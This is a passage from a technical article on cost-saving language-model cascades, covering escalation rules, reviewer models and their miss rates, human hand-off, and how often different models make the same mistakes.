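The ideal rule depends on how well the second model would do, but running that model on every query would defeat the purpose of the cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead ran both models on a set of labelled examples. They gave each example a value of +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small network to predict this value from the first model's output alone. The network beat the confidence rule in all three situations where that rule fails.

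Bouchard compared this training target with the usual one, which is whether the current model is right. The table shows how much two-model cascades improved on the best affordable single model, in percentage points. The "untrained" column uses the best of the five token-probability scores on each benchmark, which an operator could identify only with hindsight.

| Benchmark | Best untrained score | Token probabilities, trained on correctness | Token probabilities, trained on benefit | Embedding, trained on correctness | Embedding, trained on benefit |
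|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Training on benefit made a large difference to the embedding-based scores on every benchmark except MMLU, with a difference of up to 2.67 points on LiveCodeBench. For scores based on token probabilities, the difference was at most 0.58 points. A plausible reason is that embeddings capture the query's topic, which can help identify topics the fallback model handles better, while token probabilities mostly reflect the worker's uncertainty. An untrained score was still best on MMLU and SimpleQA.

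Benefit is also harder to learn. The operator needs both models' answers to every training example and has to retrain the score whenever either model changes. Only a minority of cases are rescues or harms, so there is less to learn from. In a test where the second model's strengths were hard to predict, Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even a very small network could fit its training examples closely and then fail on new pictures. If the fallback model's errors can't be predicted from the worker's output, the trained score can do no better than confidence.

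Wang and colleagues train separate predictors for rescue and harm and subtract the harm prediction from the rescue prediction, which lets the operator give harms extra weight. Their figures conflict, so they are a poor guide to how much this helps. They report that 12.4% of the test queries were rescues, but also that when the cascade escalated a quarter of the queries, 69% of those escalated were rescues, which would be at least 17% of all test queries.

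### When the score itself costs a call

Bouchard's scores need no extra generation, but a reviewing model adds the cost of a review to every query, so his gains don't carry over directly to a cascade that uses one.

The review fee affects whether the reviewer is worth having, but not whether to escalate a particular query, since the operator has already paid it by then. In the running example, a review costs 0.5 units, or 500 units per 1,000 queries. If an error does 100 units of damage, the reviewer has to prevent at least five more errors per 1,000 queries than a free score would at the same escalation rate.

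It is unclear whether Bouchard's finding about third models would hold after the change. A query that reached the third model would already have gone through two failed attempts and two reviews, so the longer cascade would cost more. But a reviewer that reads the worker's reasoning might find mistakes specific to the worker, and a third model helped in the simulations when the scores carried that kind of information.

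In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested cascades and counted the cost of a review on every query. Llama 1B wrote the answers, and Llama 8B was the fallback model. Either model could act as reviewer, and the review score was the probability the reviewer gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. They compared each cascade's accuracy gain per unit of extra cost with the gain per unit from simply switching to the larger model.

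The cascade was no more cost-effective than the switch when the small model reviewed its own answers. When the large model reviewed them, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of cost on easy school science questions and 38% more on hard ones. On two sets of medical questions, the differences (+6% and −4%) were smaller than their standard errors.

The large model is affordable as a reviewer because it reads a long answer but writes only one word, and the researchers priced output tokens at five times input tokens. A reviewer as weak as the worker may not be worth its cost, at least with models this small. The medical results suggest that even the stronger model reviews answers poorly when the questions are hard for it too.

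### When neither model is likely to be right

If the fallback model would probably fail too, the operator can keep the worker's answer, decline to answer, or ask a person. Suppose asking a person costs 40 units per query and the person is always right. For the painter question, keeping the worker's answer has an expected loss of 70 units, from a 70% chance of 100 units of damage. Escalating has an expected loss of 75, which is 10 for the call and 65 for the errors that remain, so the operator should ask a person. For the compound-interest problem, the expected loss is 40 for keeping the answer, 15 for escalating, and 40 for asking a person, so the operator should escalate.

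Fanconi and van der Schaar build this third option into their cascade, using two numbers for each answer. Confidence is the estimated chance that the answer is right. Uncertainty measures how far that estimate can be trusted, given that it rests on only 100 labelled examples. The system returns the worker's answer if confidence is high and uncertainty low. Low confidence sends the query to the larger model, and high uncertainty at either stage sends it to a person. The thresholds are meant to minimise:

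share of queries answered wrongly + price × average cost + price × share sent to a person

The experiments counted sending a query to a person as a tenth of an error. Each time the system did so, it received the correct answer and adjusted its thresholds. Across 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone on three of four question sets. The advantage was less clear on the fourth, which came from US medical board exams.

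The system's final check is questionable. After the larger model has answered, the system checks only the uncertainty, so it could return an answer that it reliably estimates to have a 35% chance of being right. The answer to the painter question would reach the user this way. A check on expected loss, like the one above, would send the question to a person instead.

A cascade can also skip the call to the stronger model when that call is unlikely to help. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) gives the small model two confidence thresholds. The small model answers above the higher threshold, escalates between the two, and abstains below the lower one. The queries it is most likely to get wrong therefore never reach the stronger model, whereas the common rule would escalate them.

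Compared with cascades in which only the last model could abstain, early abstention lowered cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average across six benchmarks, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. A combined measure of all three improved by 2.2% on average, with results on individual benchmarks ranging from 2% worse to 7.3% better. The benefit was largest when computing costs mattered a lot and unanswered queries mattered little.

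Abstaining early is less favourable if a person handles each unanswered query. At the prices above, it saves 10 units when the fallback model would have abstained anyway. It wastes 30 units when the fallback model would have answered correctly, because the query goes to a person for 40 units instead of the model for 10. So at least three in four of the small model's early abstentions must be justified.

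## How often do language models make the same mistakes?

In the running example, the worker is wrong on 200 of 1,000 queries and the fallback model on 68, and they share 60 of these errors. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 14. Shared errors limit what escalation can correct. They also weaken the review, because a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the worker will tend to accept it.

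### Ways to measure shared errors

The simplest measure is the share of queries that both models get wrong, which is 6.0% here. But two inaccurate models will often fail together by chance, and the measure doesn't show whether they give the same wrong answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. If the two models in the example gave the same wrong answer on 36 of the 60 queries they both got wrong, the rate would be 60%. This rate matters most when the reviewer solves the problem itself and accepts answers that match its own. But it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, since it could be 60% whether they both missed five questions or 500.

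The correlation of errors compares the overlap with chance. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the models' error rates and *j* is the share of queries both get wrong, then:

correlation = (*j* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

The correlation between the two models' errors is 0.46 in the example, and it would be zero if the errors were independent. The highest possible correlation depends on the models' error rates. If the worker had made all 68 of the fallback model's errors, the correlation would be 0.54, so 0.46 is close to the maximum.

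A related measure, error consistency, starts from the share of queries on which the models are both right or both wrong, and corrects it for the share their accuracies would produce by chance:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, the observed share is 85.2% and the expected share 75.9%, so error consistency is 0.39. Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that two models that were always wrong but gave different wrong answers would get a perfect score. Their measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probability each model gave to every option, so that a 51% preference counts for less than a 99% one.

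| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 6.0% | How much overlap chance would produce, and whether the answers match |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | How often both are wrong |
| Correlation of errors | 0.46 | Whether the answers match |
| Error consistency | 0.39 | Whether the answers match |
| CAPA, with four options per question and no probabilities | 0.31 | How much of the overlap comes from difficulty |

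The last three measures correct for chance by assuming that a model is equally likely to fail on every query. Real queries differ in difficulty, and this alone makes different models fail on the same queries.

### Hard questions cause shared errors

Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 2% chance of failing on an easy question and a 38% chance on a hard one, so each is wrong on 20% overall. On any given question, one model's failure has no effect on the other's. Both fail on 0.04% of the easy questions and 14.4% of the hard ones, or 7.2% of all questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across the whole set. If the first model fails, the question is probably hard, so the second model's chance of failing rises from 20% to 36%.

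The general result comes from software engineering. Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let *θ* be the proportion of possible programs that would fail on a given input. For two programs chosen independently:

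chance that both fail = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.0324 = 0.0724. Unless every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, the variance is above zero and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. High reliability doesn't remove the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but because difficulty varies, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

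In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

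Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. So the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard and also shared particular misconceptions. The same could well be true of language models trained on much of the same text.

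Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their model to programs written by different methods, and shows that this diversity makes the programs less likely to fail together. If the questions that were hard for one model were easy for the other, the two models in the example would both fail on only 0.8% of questions (0.02 × 0.38), far fewer than if their failures were independent. They would make an excellent cascade, so it matters whether real language models differ in this way.

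### Comparisons of many language models

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the HuggingFace questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Picking wrong options at random would have given about 13% and 33%.

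Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If two models independently chose among three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, they would choose the same wrong option in 54% of the cases where both were wrong. Much of the agreement may therefore come from how the questions are written. Whatever the cause, a reviewer that chooses the same wrong option as the worker is likely to miss the error.

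Models from different companies are somewhat less likely to make the same mistakes. On the HuggingFace questions that both models got wrong, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points. In 2026, Chen found a similarly small difference among 15 newer models on a mix of benchmarks, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within a provider's family of models and 0.46 across families.

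Models sold under different brands may still be the same model. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

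Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty could explain this trend. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. But CAPA calculates chance agreement from each model's average performance, so it still counts any overlap caused by varying difficulty as similarity. It isn't clear how much of the measured similarity comes from difficulty and how much from shared misconceptions. The difference matters to an operator because a differently trained fallback model might correct a misconception but can't help with a question that is too hard for every available model.

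### Judges that share the errors

Shared errors distort the results when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues had each judge mark answers as correct if they matched its own. A model then gains credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = same wrong answer − judge wrong and model right

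Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, which are wrong on 20% of questions. A weak model is wrong on 50% of questions. Both are wrong on 16% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge marks these matching errors correct, which adds 9.6 points to the weak model's measured accuracy. It also marks the weak model's correct answers wrong on the 4% of questions where only the judge is wrong, so the measured accuracy is 55.6% instead of 50%. A strong model is wrong on 10% of questions, including 8% where the judge is also wrong, and again 60% of the shared errors match. Matching errors add 4.8 points and correct answers marked wrong subtract 12, so the strong model's measured accuracy is 82.8% instead of 90%.

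The real judges followed this pattern. They overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

A judge that rules directly on an answer, as most reviewers in cascades do, can have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, at 51% against 41%.

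All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause, which could include a preference for a familiar style. Whatever the cause, a high acceptance rate in a cascade may reflect only the reviewer's similarity to the worker.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. They compared Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text, with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 grading decisions that had human grades.

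The researchers examined 84 of the wrong grades about which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same grade as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on this work, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong grade to other work with the same criterion and human grade. General strictness therefore can't explain all of the extra agreement.

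These errors do the most harm in a cascade, because the cascade keeps the first judge's confident verdicts. Escalating from Jev to one of the three language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. With more expensive fallback models, the largest gain over the best single judge at either price level was 1.7 points. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind, compared with an expected 47.9%.

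### The limit set by joint failure

Chen measured the share of queries that every model gets wrong, which is the floor on a cascade's error rate, for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

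The limit assumes perfect choices, and real systems may fall far short of it. On Chen's mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the limit was 96.7%. The best of the four routers Chen tried closed only 9% of that gap, and the uncertainty range included no gain. One router, a language model that read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model for every question.

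Researchers often report the average correlation between pairs of models' errors to indicate whether combining the models will help. For two models, the correlation and the error rates determine how often both fail. Chen proves that with three or more models, the pairwise correlations and error rates no longer determine how often all of them fail. The table shows two invented pools of three models, each answering 100 queries.

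| Number of queries | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 64 | 56 |
| Exactly one wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Exactly two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Errors by each model | 20 | 20 |
| Errors shared by each pair | 8 | 8 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | 92% |

Every pair in both pools has a correlation of 0.25, so pairwise correlations don't distinguish the pools. In pool A, the three pairs share errors on 24 different queries, while in pool B they all share errors on the same eight. A majority vote would make 24 errors in pool A and eight in pool B, reversing the ranking, so the difference also matters for panels of reviewers.

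The same problem arises in a cascade with a separate reviewer, which has three models. An operator who knows how often each pair of models errs together can't calculate from those rates alone how often the fallback model fails on the errors the reviewer catches.

Chen measured how misleading pairwise figures are by fitting a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that predicts joint failures from pairwise correlations. The copula predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual rate. A simpler version that used one average correlation for all pairs predicted 2.1%, and its shortfall grew as Chen added language models. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every language model fails, which the copula can't represent.

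The choice of correlation made an even larger difference. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary correlation of right and wrong results, which made the actual rate appear to be 32 times the predicted rate. Chen corrected this by using the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly the models' underlying tendencies to fail are related. The ratio of actual to predicted then fell to about 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

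How often all models fail also depends on the format of the questions. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, first as multiple choice and then without the options. Every multiple-choice question was answered correctly by at least one model, but all the models failed on 10 of the free-response questions (12.7%). When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will usually be right by luck, and a reviewer has no good way to identify the lucky guess. A multiple-choice test therefore probably overestimates the highest accuracy a cascade can reach when it writes its own answers.

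### Wrong labels can look like shared errors

Some of these joint failures may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so they all appear to have made the same mistake.

Even a few wrong labels can make independent errors look substantially correlated. Suppose two models have independent error rates of 5%, and 2% of the benchmark's labels are wrong and never match either model's answer. Each model then appears wrong on 6.9% of questions, and both appear wrong on 2.2%, nearly five times the rate expected if the apparent errors were independent. The apparent correlation is 0.28, although the real one is zero.

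For two models with true error rates of 30%, the same wrong labels produce a correlation of only 0.04, because real errors greatly outnumber false ones. Wrong labels could therefore make errors seem to become more similar as models improve, which is the trend Kim and Goel reported. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the overlap on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on about half of the questions Goel and colleagues used. They matter more when models are nearly perfect, as in the GSM8K cascade described earlier. It had only 27 apparent errors, or 2% of the questions, so a few wrong labels would noticeably change the result.

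Wrong labels can't account for Knight and Leveson's result, because the researchers traced the failures to 45 specific faults in the students' programs and corrected them. The evidence on grading is less secure. On the panels where several people had graded the work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on work the graders disagreed about. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions that the language models shared. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this can't explain the repeated errors on work that all the graders had marked the same.

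Kim and colleagues had a similar problem in a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and measured how the differences correlated between models. Any quirk in the human rating affects every model's difference and makes the differences look correlated, so the result probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common.

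The grading program can also make mistakes. Chen's first one misgraded long-winded answers, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to regrade everything. A panel of five language models graded the free-response science questions, and those models may have made some of the same mistakes as each other.

A corrected test set, such as the revised version of GSM8K called GSM8K-Platinum, allows a more direct check. Researchers could score the same answers against the old and new labels and see how many shared errors remain. For MATH-500, it might be enough to examine the 17 problems that all 67 models got wrong. If seven of them had wrong labels, the joint failure rate would fall from 5.2% to 3.1%.

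The pattern of answers can show where to look first. If the models give many different answers to a problem, the problem is probably just hard. If they all give the same answer and it differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the models are all making the same mistake, and finding out which takes a person or another independent source.

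## Which of the worker's errors does a reviewer let through?

A reviewer that shares the worker's mistake will probably accept it, but reviewers also accept mistakes they don't share. When the worker priced the pens at £2 each and got £24, one reviewer may misread the offer in the same way. Another could price the pens correctly if asked, yet miss the mistake in a long solution that is otherwise correct. Some reviewers barely check and accept anything that ends in a clear answer.

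Rajput and colleagues list all three as causes of a high miss rate. An operator needs to know which one is responsible, because each has a different remedy. A shared mistake calls for a reviewer that makes different mistakes, a subtle error calls for a more capable reviewer, and a lax reviewer needs a stricter prompt or threshold.

### Telling the causes apart

A lax reviewer is the easiest kind to recognise because it accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The reviewer in the running example accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, so its verdicts are informative. If it accepted 85% of wrong answers, its verdicts would carry almost no information.

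Strictness alone can also produce a low miss rate, so a miss rate means little without the false-rejection rate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a language-model judge to find errors in answers that an assistant had written from retrieved documents. When they attached a document belonging to a different question, the judge found 76% of the errors that people had marked, up from 61% with no document. But it also made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer instead of 12.4. The judge found more errors because it complained more, and some of the extra complaints happened to match real errors. A small language model decided which complaints matched which errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

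Separating shared mistakes from subtle ones is harder. One way is to have several models review their own and each other's wrong answers. The table shows invented miss rates for two models.

| | Reviewing A's errors | Reviewing B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% |

On average, the models accept 50% of their own errors and 35% of each other's. Each model counts once as worker and once as reviewer in each average, so a lenient reviewer or a worker with subtle errors would raise both averages equally. The 15-point gap therefore comes from something specific to a model reviewing itself.

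*Verification Mirage* (2026) applies the same idea to six models that answered questions about medical images. Even after the paper adjusts for each reviewer's general leniency and for how readily reviewers accept each worker's errors, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This may be because the reviewer repeats the misconception behind the error or because it favours a familiar kind of answer, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

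### Measured miss rates

Rajput and colleagues measured miss rates without any retraining in two sets of tests. In one, GPT-4o mini reviewed Qwen2.5 workers of different sizes on GSM8K. In the other, three OpenAI models reviewed the 7B worker on the harder problems in MATH. (The "B" stands for billions of parameters.)

| Problems | Worker | Reviewer | Wrong answers reviewed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
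|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 0.5B | GPT-4o mini | about 170 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o mini | about 78 | 0.55 | 0.44–0.66 |
| Hard MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | about 78 | 0.42 | 0.32–0.53 |
| Hard MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 | about 78 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Hard MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | about 78 | 0.09 | 0.04–0.17 |

Each GSM8K worker answered 300 problems, and the widths of the intervals imply the numbers of wrong answers shown. For MATH, the paper gives 200 problems in one place and 300 in another, but 200 fits its other figures. The GSM8K miss rate levels off from 7B up, and the intervals are too wide to rank the three largest workers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini are also too close to rank.

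All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and by late 2026 they are well behind the models an operator would choose, so the miss rates probably don't apply to those newer models. It matters more whether better workers make errors that are harder to catch, since cheap models keep improving.

### Why better workers' errors get through

Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise on GSM8K to stronger workers making more convincing mistakes, which the same reviewer catches less often. They treat this as separate from shared errors because the reviewer stayed the same. But a stronger worker may also share more of the reviewer's errors, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In that case, the test changes both how convincing the errors are and how many the reviewer shares.

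Question difficulty can't fully explain why the reviewer accepted more of the stronger worker's errors, even if that worker fails only on harder questions, where any wrong answer would be difficult to catch. The reviewer accepted about 20 of the 0.5B worker's 170 wrong answers and about 43 of the 14B worker's 78. If the larger worker had only stopped making some of the smaller one's mistakes, the number accepted could not have risen. It roughly doubled, so the larger worker must have given wrong answers that the reviewer was more likely to accept than the smaller worker's answers to the same questions.

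That argument assumes that the answers marked wrong really were wrong. If the answer key or the grading program is mistaken, a reviewer that accepts a correct answer appears to have missed an error, and this distorts a strong worker's miss rate most. If 2% of the labels were wrong, or six in 300, and the 14B worker answered all six of those questions correctly, removing them would lower its miss rate only from 0.55 to about 0.51. For the rate to fall to 0.12, about 38 of the 78 apparent errors would have to be correct answers.

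Wrong labels alone are unlikely to account for that many, but strict grading might, because the program accepted a worker's final answer only if it exactly matched the key. The 32B worker had 67 apparent errors in 300 school-level problems, or 22%, which seems high for a model of that size. Someone would have to read those 67 answers to find out how many are real mistakes.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Variation in Verification* because they compared workers on the same questions. They used 15 models as both workers and reviewers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every model answered each problem 64 times, and they measured error detection only on problems that every model got wrong at least once.

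When reviewing mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B, the stronger worker, comes from the same developer as the reviewer, which could account for part of the difference. However, stronger workers' errors were harder to catch for nearly all reviewers and in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught. This is further evidence against the idea that stronger workers' errors are harder to catch because they occur on harder questions.

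Choosing problems that every model sometimes fails tends to pick out ones with a wrong answer key. But wrong keys could explain the whole rise from 0.32 to 0.83 only if at least three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's "errors" were right answers, which isn't plausible.

Weaker workers often contradicted themselves within a solution. Stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A language model that classified the solutions found fewer surface errors as workers became stronger, which supports the subtlety explanation.

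A reviewer can let more errors through when the worker is more accurate. In the GSM8K test, the reviewer missed errors on about 7% of all queries with the 0.5B worker and 14% with the 14B worker. The cascade still costs far less to run with the 14B worker, because the errors caught would send only about 12% of all queries to the fallback model, compared with half with the 0.5B worker.

Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they used GPT-4o as a reviewer to filter many answers to each problem. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

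### The price of a stronger reviewer

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the reviewer on hard MATH cut the number of missed errors from about 33 to four. Rajput and colleagues conclude that such a strong reviewer cancels the saving, because it escalated 46% of the queries. By the escalation formula, though, only about 9 of those 46 percentage points were false rejections, meaning correct answers that the reviewer escalated. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the escalation rate runs from 39% to 53%. With the other figures held fixed, false rejections could therefore account for 2 to 16 points.

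Most of GPT-4.1's extra escalations were useful. GPT-4o mini caught about 45 of the 78 errors, so it escalated at least 22.5% of the queries. GPT-4.1 caught 29 more errors and added at most 47 calls to the fallback model. At the running example's price of 10 units per call, those calls cost at most about 16 units for each extra error caught, or about 23 units for each error avoided if the fallback model corrects 70% of them. These figures exclude the higher price of GPT-4.1's review.

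The price of the review can cancel the saving, and the escalation rate doesn't include it. Suppose a maths problem takes 200 tokens to state and 2,000 to solve, and the reviewer writes a 200-token verdict. At the November prices given earlier, GPT-6.2 Sol solves it for 2.0 cents and GPT-6.2 Astra for 8.2. A review costs 0.6 cents with Sol and 2.6 with Astra. If Astra reviews every answer and redoes the 46% that are escalated, the cascade costs about 8.4 cents per problem, slightly more than having Astra solve every problem.

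Even with a perfect reviewer at Astra's price, the cascade would save only 5%. So Rajput and colleagues may be right that a strong reviewer costs too much, but the reason is that the worker is often wrong and the reviewer reads every answer at full price. If GPT-6 Luna did the Sol worker's job for 0.1 cents, the cascade would cost 6.4 cents and save about a fifth, assuming Luna was as accurate and its errors were no harder to catch.

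A stronger reviewer doesn't always have a lower miss rate either. Zhou and colleagues compared each reviewer's own ability to solve problems with how well it judged other models' solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the two rose together almost linearly. On hard mathematics problems, the average share of right and wrong answers judged correctly levelled off at about 65% as reviewers became more capable. GPT-4o also had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the worker was strong.

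This is consistent with the large improvement on hard MATH. Zhou and colleagues called a problem hard if the models solved it in only 10% to 30% of attempts, whereas GPT-4.1 could probably solve most of the MATH problems it reviewed. An operator can test a candidate reviewer in advance by having it solve a sample of the queries.

A reviewer's ability also affects false rejections. Zhou and colleagues noticed that reviewers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, the reviewer's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

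### When a model reviews its own answer

The cheapest arrangement uses one model as both worker and reviewer. The reviewer might then miss errors because it would make all the same ones itself, or because models are poor at questioning their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the second explanation by showing 14 open models the same mistake in two ways. The mistake appeared either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. None of the models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

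| Test set | Mistake in the model's reply | Same mistake in the user's message | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted errors | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| 448 problems with errors from real model solutions | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The figures show how often the models reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the mistake is in the model's own reply:

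blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with own mistake / accuracy with user's mistake)

On the planted GSM8K errors, the blind spot is 1 − 0.18/0.88, or about 79%. The average across models and test sets was 64.5%, but reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot, so the models could already correct such mistakes.

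Review in a cascade is normally a separate call that presents the worker's answer as material to check, as in Tsui's user-message version. This avoids the blind spot, though it requires one review. These results therefore don't mean that a model misses 64.5% of its own errors when it acts as reviewer in a cascade.

Putting a mistake in the user's message doesn't help a model much when it's one the model really made. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65% of the planted GSM8K errors presented this way. When Tsui did the same with 274 of the model's natural errors, it corrected only 10%, or 12% without the two hardest question sets. Across the tests of natural errors, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%.

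A reviewer only has to reject a wrong answer, not find the right one, so its miss rate could be lower than these figures suggest. Still, the contrast is large. The planted GSM8K errors were in problems the model could often solve, whereas the natural errors were in problems it had already failed. A fresh call can stop a model from continuing with a mistake, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

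Better models have this problem too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models that solved more problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. One likely reason is that a strong reasoning model has already checked its work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors are ones the model's first check missed, so paying for a second check by the same model gains little.

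### A reviewer from another family

More careful reading only helps with errors that the reviewer is able to recognise. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) separates these from a "common-mode blind spot", errors for which a whole family of reviewers has no signal. For a single reviewer that never rejects an answer in its blind spot:

miss rate = blind share + (1 − blind share) × chance of overlooking a recognisable error

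In the running example, the miss rate of 30% could arise because the reviewer is blind to 10% of the worker's errors and has a 22% chance of overlooking each of the others. A better prompt might reduce the 22%, but it would not bring the miss rate below 10%. Going lower requires a reviewer with a different blind spot, new evidence, or a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

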